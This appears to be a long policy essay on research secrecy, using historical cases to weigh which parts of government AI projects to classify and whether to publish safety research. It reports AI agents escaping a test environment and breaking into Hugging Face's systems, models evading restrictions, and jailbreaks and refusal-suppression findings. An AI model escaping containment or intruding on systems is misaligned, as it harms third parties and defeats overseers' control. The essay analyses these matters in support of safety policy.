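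The Manhattan Project is evidence to the contrary. It built two types of bomb in about three years while keeping nearly everything secret. It also acted quickly on bad news. In 1944 Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors gave off too many stray neutrons to work in the planned gun-type bomb. Within months, Los Alamos had abandoned that bomb and reorganised around implosion.

Two conditions helped. Oppenheimer held regular meetings at which scientists from different parts of Los Alamos discussed each other's problems, so the laboratory was fairly open internally. The project also had an unusually large share of the country's talent. The Defense Science Board pointed out that most of the best scientists and engineers worked full-time on classified research during the war, and thought it would be exceedingly difficult to bring together such a range of people under tight restrictions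 in 1970.

The secrecy did not stop Soviet intelligence. Feynman's friend Klaus Fuchs was passing it the bomb's secrets, so for a time Soviet physicists had information about the bomb that the Army was withholding from its own workers in Tennessee.

### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s, physicists at the Livermore laboratory were trying to build an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that could destroy Soviet missiles in space. It became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, often called Star Wars. To test the laser, they had to explode a nuclear device underground and measure the beam at the same moment.

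The measurements turned out to be unreliable. According to *Evaluation of DOE's Answers to Questions on X-Ray Laser Experiment* (1986), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the Energy Department explained that the pulse interacted strongly with the instrument measuring it. A bright reading therefore did not necessarily mean the beam was equally bright. Livermore's own scientists raised the problem when they analysed the test data. The laboratory briefed the missile defence office on its results in June 1985 and had to present corrected figures in July.

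The public found out that November, when the reporter Robert Scheer wrote that scientists at Los Alamos had also warned about the instrument. The Los Angeles Times objected in an editorial on his findings, *Shadow Over 'Star Wars'*, that Livermore was going ahead with a $30 million test instead of waiting six months to a year for new equipment. Thirty members of Congress asked for a delay, but the Pentagon refused.

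GAO later concluded that the instrument had no "design flaw" and that the test had not needed to wait. It said it could not explain in an unclassified document why it found no flaw. An outside physicist therefore had to choose between a newspaper's account of secret criticism and GAO's unexplained conclusion.

The affair partly supports secret peer review. GAO interviewed everyone the newspaper had named as a critic or reviewer and found that all were programme participants or peer reviewers. They had identified the problem without help from open science, and managers had changed some of the equipment. They generally supported the programme, and none doubted that the device had produced some laser light.

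Senior officials sometimes heard less cautious claims. Edward Teller, who had helped found the Livermore laboratory and had sat on the Defense Science Board's secrecy panel, wrote to Reagan's science adviser in December 1983 that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that one laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile, if they all rose into its view. Livermore had never tested that version in a nuclear explosion.

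Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, drafted letters to correct both claims. In his letter to Nitze, he called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, said he preferred that the letters not go out, and Woodruff did not send them, according to GAO's *Accuracy of Statements Concerning DOE's X-Ray Laser Research Program* (1988). Woodruff resigned from the post in 1985. He later said the laboratory had forced him out and relegated him to entry-level status, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*. The dispute became public only when a group opposed to the missile defence programme released the details.

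But the laboratory did not silence Woodruff completely. GAO found that he had given his views in person to both the science adviser and Nitze, though he never reached the national security adviser or the head of the CIA, who had heard similar claims. His own official statements had resembled most of the statements he objected to, and Livermore scientists who knew the programme disagreed about whether Teller's claims were accurate. A congressman called GAO's findings biased and demanded a retraction, which GAO refused in 1989 (The Scientist, *National Lab Briefs*, 1989).

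Managers discourage criticism in unclassified organisations too, but secrecy made the problem worse here because Woodruff could not take the data to a journal and physicists outside the programme could not examine them. The United States never built the weapon.

### Clipper and the Data Encryption Standard

Outsiders eventually examined some of the secret work in cryptography, so its quality is easier to judge. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in, using keys that government agencies held. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret.

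To reassure the public, the government let five outside cryptographers study Skipjack under secrecy rules. In July 1993 they reported no significant risk that anyone would break it by a shortcut. They had worked quickly and relied partly on the NSA's own tests, and they left the wider system for a later report.

The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype device from the same programme without seeing the secret cipher. He found that the safeguard meant to guarantee police access was so weak that a determined user could bypass it and still use the strong encryption.

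The reviewers seem to have been right about the cipher. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, academics soon broke weakened versions of it but found no practical attack on the full version. However, the panel had reported only on the cipher, and the flaw was in the system around it.

The Data Encryption Standard shows secret research at its best. IBM designed the cipher in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it for unclassified use in 1977. The cipher was public, but IBM and the NSA did not explain some design choices. Many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness.

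In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, looks for patterns in how the encrypted versions differ, and uses them to work out the key. The attack defeated several other ciphers, but the government's standard resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the design at IBM, explained that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the cipher to withstand it. They had kept quiet after talking to the NSA, because the attack was powerful against many other ciphers.

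A small secret group was therefore about sixteen years ahead of the published literature, and it used its lead to make a better standard. The lead was easier to keep because the academic field was tiny in 1974. But the standard had no comparable protection against linear cryptanalysis, a different method that Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993, so its designers probably did not know about it.

Keeping differential cryptanalysis secret did much of its harm to other people. Japanese engineers who published a cipher called FEAL in 1987 had no warning about the technique, which broke early versions of their cipher. IBM and the NSA also faced years of suspicion about design choices that had made the Data Encryption Standard stronger.

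### Cleared reviewers and open critics

JASON is the best-known attempt to bring independent critics into secret work. Since 1960 its members, mostly university scientists with security clearances, have spent part of each summer on technical questions from the government. They have permanent jobs elsewhere, so they can give an agency unwelcome answers without ruining their careers. According to the press reports that GAO investigated, JASON was among the groups that found serious technical problems with the X-ray laser.

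JASON has also reported findings that made its sponsors' plans harder to defend. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' studies of ageing plutonium and agreed that the cores of most warheads should last at least a century. That weakened the case for quickly building a large factory to make replacement cores, but the government still published the finding.

JASON's independence is limited because it needs sponsors. In 2002 DARPA ended its support after JASON refused to admit members the agency had chosen. In 2019 the Pentagon ended the group's contract. JASON survived both times because other officials still wanted its advice. A panel that depended on a single government AI project might not survive losing its sponsor.

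A panel like this can replace much of what open review provides on a well-defined technical question. The Skipjack reviewers gave a sound answer on the cipher in a few weeks. But a panel is a poor substitute for unsolicited criticism. Blaze chose his own target and could publish without the sponsor's consent. Cleared reviewers would come closer to that independence if they could pick their own questions, inspect the whole system, and report to Congress as well as to the programme's managers, but they would still be a few dozen people selected by invitation.

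### Fusion research after 1958

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began research on controlled fusion in secret, because a fusion reactor would release many neutrons, which a government could use to make plutonium for bombs. Each country also hoped for a lead in a new source of energy.

By the late 1950s these reasons looked weaker. A working reactor was much further away than the first researchers had hoped. In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov openly described some of his country's fusion experiments in a lecture at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. The United States and Britain released more of their own work over the next two years. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958, the three countries presented their programmes to each other.

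The research groups found that they had tried many of the same ideas, such as squeezing hot gas with a magnetic field, and had run into the same instabilities. Each had spent years learning about difficulties that the others already knew about.

Openness in fusion research did not produce a power station or prevent mistakes. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, but they withdrew the claim a few months later after further measurements at Harwell.

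But openness allowed scientists to settle a dispute much like the one over the X-ray laser. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported unusually high temperatures in a device called a tokamak, and many Western physicists doubted the measurements. The following year a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed them. Princeton then converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak, and laboratories elsewhere built their own. Livermore's doubters could not similarly invite a foreign team with a different instrument.

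The Defense Science Board gave other examples of fields that advanced after governments opened them. American work on microwave electronics and computers gained from the release of wartime research in 1946, and reactor research sped up after declassification in the mid-1950s. These histories suggest that openness helped, but they lack a comparison with similar fields that stayed secret. Governments tend to declassify a field when it has civilian uses or little remaining military value, and a field with civilian uses might have grown quickly anyway.

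### Secret patents in the Second World War

The economist Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found a better comparison in patent applications that the United States Patent Office ordered into secrecy during the Second World War. The orders covered about 11,200 applications, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Applicants could not disclose their inventions without permission, and the office would not grant their patents. It lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

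Gross identified 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He excluded Manhattan Project patents, most of which stayed secret. He compared the secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year, including 13,131 that officials had considered for secrecy but did not restrict.

A direct comparison would mislead, because officials chose important inventions. On average, other inventors later cited the secret patents more often than ordinary ones, not less. Gross therefore used the single release date. An application filed in 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 stayed secret for months. He measured the gap in later citations between secret and ordinary patents filed in each year, then asked how the gap changed:

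Effect of shorter secrecy = (secret − ordinary, filed 1945) − (secret − ordinary, filed 1940)

Among applicants without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original, and it faded after that. Gross describes this as a lost generation of follow-on work. People still built on the secret inventions, but later.

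Companies with a high share of secret applications in a field were also more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small firms and those without a government research contract. At the chemical company Du Pont, about a tenth of the new terms from ordinary patents appeared in the product catalogues of 1944 and 1946, but almost none of the new terms from secret patents did.

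Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations for companies with wartime research contracts. These companies could ask permission to share inventions with military suppliers, and they had a customer. This fits the Manhattan Project, where secrecy harmed people inside a large, well-funded network less than people outside it.

The secrecy also worked. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in books and other patents jumped only in 1945, when the orders began to lift.

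His results don't directly measure the quality of research. Citation records begin only in 1947. Patent examiners made most of the citations, so a citation shows that two inventions were related rather than that one inventor had learned from the other. The orders also stopped owners from profiting from their inventions as well as stopping people from sharing them, so a small company that left a field may have been reacting to the lost income.

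### How long secrets last

Secrecy does this harm for very little benefit if the secret soon leaks. The Defense Science Board guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for about five years on average, and warned the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for vital information. Rivals could steal it or discover it independently. The panel noted that neither Britain nor China took long to develop the hydrogen bomb, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. It thought the government could classify perhaps 90% less technical information, and should concentrate secrecy on detailed designs and manufacturing techniques.

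The panel included both weapons scientists and sceptics of secrecy, which gives its advice some weight, but it did not base these numbers on a data set. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for about three times as long as the panel's five-year average. Soviet cryptographers may have known about it, though, and the panel worried about that kind of leak. It suspected that secrecy sometimes keeps information from friends more effectively than from enemies, as it did at Oak Ridge.

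### AI safety research

The Oak Ridge hazard has a close parallel in AI. An engineer who connects a secret model to a computer network needs to know whether testers have caught it evading its restrictions. A compartment could keep the test results from the engineer, and the official who drew its boundaries might not see why the engineer needed them. The project could give everyone who works with the model the hazard information and the reasons behind it without publishing either, as the colonel eventually did at Oak Ridge.

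The Manhattan Project's success is a weaker guide to how secrecy affects AI safety research. Its scientists found out whether their design worked when they tested it in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Safety researchers have no such test, because a model that behaves well in every trial may still behave badly in a situation nobody tried. Their position is more like that of the X-ray laser team, whose claims depended on the accuracy of its instruments. When researchers can't be sure what a measurement means, they gain a lot from outsiders who measure in a different way.

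AI also has more outsiders who could check results. Nobody could check Livermore's results without a nuclear explosion, but a university group can repeat many safety experiments on a model with public weights. Classifying a general method for detecting deception would therefore shut out many capable critics. Classifying a finding about one secret government model would do less damage, because outsiders couldn't reproduce it anyway, and a cleared panel with full access to the model might replace most of the review it would have had.

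Gross's evidence on companies that left a field depends heavily on patents and lost sales, which matter less to most safety researchers. His finding that a generation of follow-on work was lost is more worrying. A delay of three or four years was tolerable for synthetic materials, but in AI it would last longer than several generations of models.

A laboratory that discovers a way around a model's safeguards faces a choice like IBM's in 1974. It can protect its own model and stay silent, which keeps the method from attackers but leaves other developers as exposed as the designers of FEAL. IBM built in its defence before anyone used the cipher, whereas AI developers often discover a weakness after release and have no complete fix for it. The Defense Science Board accepted secrecy about the major weaknesses of military systems, particularly until engineers had repaired them, but insisted that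 secrecy must not stop people from recognising or fixing them.

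## Is it enough to keep model weights and security measures secret?

Secrecy can hide mistakes and delay later work, so a government has good reason to classify as little of an AI project as it safely can. The narrowest workable rule would probably classify only the model weights and the security measures that protect them. Training methods, evaluations and safety research would stay unclassified.

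No prominent author seems to have proposed this rule as a whole, but several have argued for parts of it. Sella Nevo, who led work on protecting weights at the research organisation RAND, comes closest to the rule's position on what to protect. He says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that the strictest security would apply only to a project's most sensitive components, because most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the weights of the most advanced model. But he was explaining who would have to work in sealed rooms, and he didn't argue that everyone else should publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for some of the openness, proposing that the law require companies to disclose their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risks.

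In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) proposed more secrecy for riskier models. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be transparent and run safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for "particularly sensitive assets" such as weights and new algorithms and architectures. The methods of building high-risk models would also become state secrets.

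Arnold, a political scientist, has written extensively on the harms of government secrecy, so he doesn't recommend secrecy lightly. Even his middle tier covers more than model weights and security measures, because it includes new algorithms, which are training methods. A government project would presumably aim to build the most capable models, so most of its work would fall into his top tier.

### The case for protecting weights

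Weights are easy to single out because they are a definite object. A classification guide can cover them in one line, and engineers can usually tell whether a file contains them. They are also easy to steal. The files can run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers points out that copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, points out that a thief who copies a model's weights has no research left to do. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. It distinguished 38 ways of attacking weights and set out five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. One early step is to keep weights on servers and off laptops, which removes many opportunities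 for theft.

Readers of a paper lose little if it leaves out the weights, because they can't learn why a model works by reading a trillion numbers. The omission matters more to researchers who want to experiment on the model itself. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, listed slower progress in safety and interpretability research among the possible harms of restricting weights. Outsiders can do much of this research on models with published weights, as long as those models don't fall too far behind the ones whose weights are secret.

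Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't protect its abilities once outsiders can use the model. They can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, which developers call distillation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that about 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distil the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. A government that classified a model's weights would therefore also have to limit who could query the model, and how much.

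### Security measures and Kerckhoffs's principle

An intruder who knows where a cluster's sensors are can plan a route around them, so the specimen guide entry made their configuration Secret. The weights of a leading model would also attract unusually capable intruders. AI Frontiers describes spy agencies with more than 1,000 staff that could recruit insiders, tamper with hardware and study a building's power use for clues about the model inside. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop such attackers from stealing weights.

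Cryptographers have long objected to defences that work only while they stay hidden. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design, so that only the key has to stay secret. Users can replace a stolen key quickly, but a stolen design means new equipment for everyone. The design will probably leak, because many people need to know it. Outsiders also need to examine the design to find its flaws, as Matt Blaze did with a device from the Clipper programme.

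Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should build a system that would remain secure if its plans were published. They may still keep the plans secret to slow an intruder down, so the principle does not require them to publish every defence, though it is often taken as an argument for doing so.

The principle also applies better to ciphers than to buildings. A modern key has so many possible values that nobody can try them all, so an attacker who knows everything except the key still can't break the cipher. A data centre relies on hundreds of locks, rules, suppliers and employees, and some of them will have weaknesses that its managers haven't found. Nevo makes a similar point about models. Cryptographers know from decades of trial and error that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it, but nobody has comparable evidence about a model connected to the internet.

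This inexperience supports the Defense Science Board's exception for unrepaired weaknesses, but it is also a reason to let outsiders criticise the general approach. RAND already publishes its lists of attacks and recommended defences. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), published in redacted form, warns that Chinese components could carry hidden back doors into American data centres. A government project could likewise publish its security standards and classify the settings, passwords and unrepaired faults. If its defences would fail once their general design leaked, improving them would matter more than keeping the design secret.

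### Aschenbrenner's objection

A more serious problem with the narrow rule is that it leaves out training methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that methods were at that point even more important to protect than weights. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights alone would do China little good. But the companies were already developing the methods for much more powerful models, and a rival that stole those methods could train its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that some methods are in some respects more valuable than any single model, because a developer can reuse them across generations of models.

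Researchers usually measure better methods by how much less computation a developer needs to reach the same performance. In language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the amount halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold gain each year. If methods improve by a factor of g a year, a rival whose methods are t years old needs this many times the leader's computing power to match it:

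Extra computing power = gᵗ

If methods improve threefold a year, a rival two years behind needs 3² = 9 times as much computing power. The threefold figure is uncertain. The 2024 study behind it, by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every 5 to 14 months. If it halves every five months, methods improve about 5.3-fold a year and the rival needs 28 times as much. If it halves every fourteen months, the rival needs only 3.3 times as much. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, which would mean 16 times as much.

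Aschenbrenner's own rate was close to threefold a year, and he expected American companies to build up an advantage worth 10 to 100 times the computing power if they kept their secrets. At his rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years of secrecy and a hundredfold one takes four, although he also expected some gains that this measure leaves out. He compared this with American export controls on chips, which he thought raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. On these numbers, leaking one year's methods would cancel the effect of the chip controls.

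The arithmetic supports him on the value of methods, but a thief still needs chips to use them. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A company with a tenth of the leader's computing power and methods two years old is in effect 90 times behind. Stealing the methods would cut that to ten times, though the gain might be smaller because some methods save more computation in larger training runs. Stealing the weights would give the company the leader's current model without any training, but it would fall behind again when the leader trained the next one.

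### The cost of protecting methods

Methods are much harder to keep secret than weights. They exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some take only a few sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways methods could leak, and the experts they consulted were especially worried about staff who talk too freely or work for a foreign government.

Defending methods against the most capable states would change how researchers work. Under the strictest of the report's five levels, staff could not work remotely on protected methods, would face limits on travel and might live on site. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts disagreed about whether the benefits would justify these restrictions. Vetting would be another obstacle, since by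 some measures nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers.

Aschenbrenner thinks the secrets can be protected. He estimates that only dozens of people at a company need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and he points to trading firms that keep secrets an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. The comparison is weaker for AI developers because they usually sell access to their models, and rivals can study what the models do. A trading firm never has to show anyone its product, and neither would a government with a secret model.

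He also argues that America would do better to keep 90% of its research speed and its secrets than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. This depends on how much secrecy slows research. A project that loses a tenth of its speed loses about 1.2 months of progress each year, and one that loses a third loses four months. To protect the project's lead, secrecy would have to delay rivals by more than that each year. This test is a little too strict where rivals mostly copy the leader, since they would slow down along with it.

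### How quickly rivals catch up

Defenders of the narrow rule can reply that rivals will soon learn the methods anyway, by rediscovering them, hiring people who know them or stealing them. The best available measure of how soon is the time by which models with published weights lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI scores both on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

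The true lag is probably longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Companies also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On the other hand, Amodei estimated in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks may not measure the cyber capabilities he meant.

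Some individual methods have spread just as fast. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later, whereas open developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, within seven months of its release. As with the Smyth Report, knowing that something works helps others copy it.

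These cases occurred even though the companies were already withholding a great deal. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published more of their methods, which American companies can copy without publishing their own.

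Aschenbrenner expected this withholding to greatly widen the gap between closed and open models within a couple of years, unless the secrets leaked. Two years later, Epoch AI's figure for the average lag had grown by only about a month. That counts against his forecast, but not necessarily against his argument, because he also described the companies' security as dreadful. The short lag could mean that nobody can keep training methods secret for long, or that the companies have never seriously tried.

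The lag is also an imperfect measure of how methods spread, because it compares finished models. Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation as OpenAI. If methods become three times as efficient each year, nearly six months of progress would cut the computation needed by a factor of only about 1.7. Moonshot must have made up the rest in other ways, which could include its own research, distillation or tuning for the benchmarks.

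Distillation matters most for a government project. Epoch AI considers it the most convincing explanation of how developers with little computing power keep up, and thinks it can cut the computation they need severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, so a government that kept its model off the market might hold a lead for longer than the companies do, even with its training methods unclassified.

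Companies would still have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret even if the methods were unclassified. A rule covering only weights and security measures would matter more to university groups and government scientists, who could publish work on training without a security review, and to foreign researchers, who could take part without a clearance.

### When each rule would be right

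The narrow rule would be enough if rivals would learn most methods within months whatever the project did, and lacked the computing power to make full use of the rest. The commercial record gives some support to the first condition. The second holds for now. Epoch AI doubts that the gap between American and Chinese developers will narrow much in the next two or three years, but is much less sure about the longer term. The project would also have to protect its weights, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible against a determined state.

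Aschenbrenner would be right about a method if rivals had the chips to exploit it but could not infer it from the model's behaviour, and if the people who understood it kept quiet. Such secrets can last, as differential cryptanalysis did at IBM and the NSA, but far more people are looking for better training methods now than were studying ciphers then. Even a shorter delay could be valuable if the leader used it to make its models safe, as Aschenbrenner hopes. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, similarly concludes that export controls and related tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

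Whether these conditions hold depends on the method, which is a reason not to classify training methods as a whole. An official could classify one unpublished breakthrough, explain why outsiders were unlikely to find it soon, and end the secrecy when someone else published it. Scaling studies, data-cleaning techniques and most other methods AI researchers work on would not meet these conditions.

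## Can safety research be published without giving away capabilities?

Many safety methods are also training methods, so classifying an important advance in training could hide a way to make models safer, and publishing all safety research could reveal a way to make them more capable.

### Why a rival should have safety methods

The argument for publishing starts from the fact that anyone who builds a powerful model, including a rival state, has to make it do what its operators intend and find out when it doesn't. A developer without a good method for this will probably use a poor one rather than stop.

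An unsafe model can also harm people who had nothing to do with building it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. A rival state's agents could do the same to an American company. The United States therefore benefits when a rival's models are safer, unlike when its missiles are more accurate. Finally, outsiders find errors that a project's own staff miss, as Matt Blaze did with the Clipper device.

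This argument is weaker for military models. A model that reliably follows orders is more useful to an army, so a method that prevents accidents could also strengthen a rival's forces. Whether publishing is worthwhile then depends on which is more dangerous, a rival losing control of its model or a rival using a model it controls.

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, thought that openness about safety measures was plausibly good for both present and future generations. He considered openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities riskier because it could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with a year's lead can spend three months on safety and still come first. With only a month's lead, it might have to choose between winning and using any safety method that takes time or limits performance.

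His distinction is easy to apply only when safety methods can be separated from capabilities, and often they can't be. A method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product, and a study of how a safeguard fails can help someone get around it.

### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether a publication helps people who would misuse a technology more than it helps people trying to stop them. They were responding to a debate about GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics, drawing on arguments from computer security, replied that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown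 University built and published their own version to show how easy it was.

Those arguments often work for software flaws, because a programmer can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers couldn't assume the same of their own field. In their framework, the balance depends mainly on these conditions:

- Whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from each other.
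- Whether attackers could use it. Publication helps most those who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it.
- Whether defenders would learn something new, and how many more people would start working on a solution.
- Whether an effective solution exists.
- How cheaply and quickly the solution can reach everyone who needs it.

Publishing nuclear engineering research does little to help defenders, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear attack. Publishing a flaw in a lock can also do little for defenders, because the flaw can be hard to fix. In 2003 Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Many of the weaknesses that AI can exploit are similarly hard to fix. Criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no software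 update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

They were writing mainly about deliberate misuse, however. Much safety research concerns models that do harm nobody intended, which they discuss only in an appendix. The remedy there is to fix the model, and the developers who would read the research are best placed to do that. The case for publishing should therefore be stronger for safety research than for AI research as a whole.

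They also thought researchers should ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is good advice for scientists, but an official can't set rules for foreign laboratories, and classifying a result at home achieves little if one of them is about to publish it.

Later work has partly answered the question of whether solutions exist. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to fix ten common failures. These included deception, agreeing with a user who is wrong, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and used the score to choose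 what to try next. The researchers measured success on each test as

Share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 40% to 85% would have closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

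So once someone has described a failure well enough to measure it, other developers can often find at least a partial fix with little effort. The experiment can't show that this is true of failures that are too rare or too new to have a test. It also doesn't help with the last condition on the list, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

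### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known safety method that became a product technique. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score r. The standard formula is

Probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

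If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability is about 73%. The developers then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare pairs of its attempts about 900 times. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, trained by a similar method, was released that November.

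The method made what the models had already learned much easier to use. It also helped start the commercial race, the effect Bostrom worried about, though nobody can say how much later the race would have begun without the 2017 paper.

Even so, keeping the method secret would probably have been a mistake. Other researchers had already trained systems on human judgements, so a competent rival could have found it independently. Developers also needed it, because they had few other practical ways to make a language model decline harmful requests. Safety researchers still build on it. When Chen and colleagues had agents try to stop a model from seeking power, 95% of the agents' methods used preference optimisation, a related family of techniques that also trains on comparisons.

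A government project with a similar discovery could publish the method and withhold the data. Meta's Llama 2-Chat relied on over 1.4 million human comparisons, which are much harder to reproduce than the method. But withholding data may protect less than it used to. In one of the 2026 experiments, training on about 2,400 examples brought an early version of a Claude model close to the released version's scores on the ten failures.

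### Interpretability research

Most interpretability research is general science. If it succeeds, developers could examine a model's internals to check whether it is deceiving them, instead of relying on its outputs.

Safety research can contribute to capabilities. In Anthropic's experiments, agents produced cleaner training examples using activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal representations while it writes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. One of the agents' methods searched the strong model's internal states for signs of which answers were true. It closed 93% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers.

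People will need methods like this to supervise models that know more than they do, but a developer could also use them to improve performance in any field where correct answers are scarce. The gain may be smaller in practice than in the laboratory. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best methods in Anthropic's production training, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance.

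Interpretability research can also expose weaknesses. In 2024 researchers found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal representations. The agents working on jailbreaks used this finding to help strengthen refusals, but someone with the model's weights could use it to suppress them. Because the attack requires access to the model's internals, a project that guards its weights can publish such findings with little risk to its own model. Open models are more exposed, although their users can already weaken the safeguards through further training.

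Interpretability research should therefore be open by default. But an official would have reason to withhold a description of a secret model's internal weaknesses, or a study whose main result is a much cheaper way to train models.

### A weakness in a deployed model's safeguards

Suppose a government team discovers a way to word requests that gets a commercial model to answer questions it should refuse. The discovery adds nothing to what the model can do, but anyone who can copy the wording can use it at once. Publishing before the developer has a fix helps attackers more than defenders, but withholding the discovery leaves every other model with the same weakness exposed.

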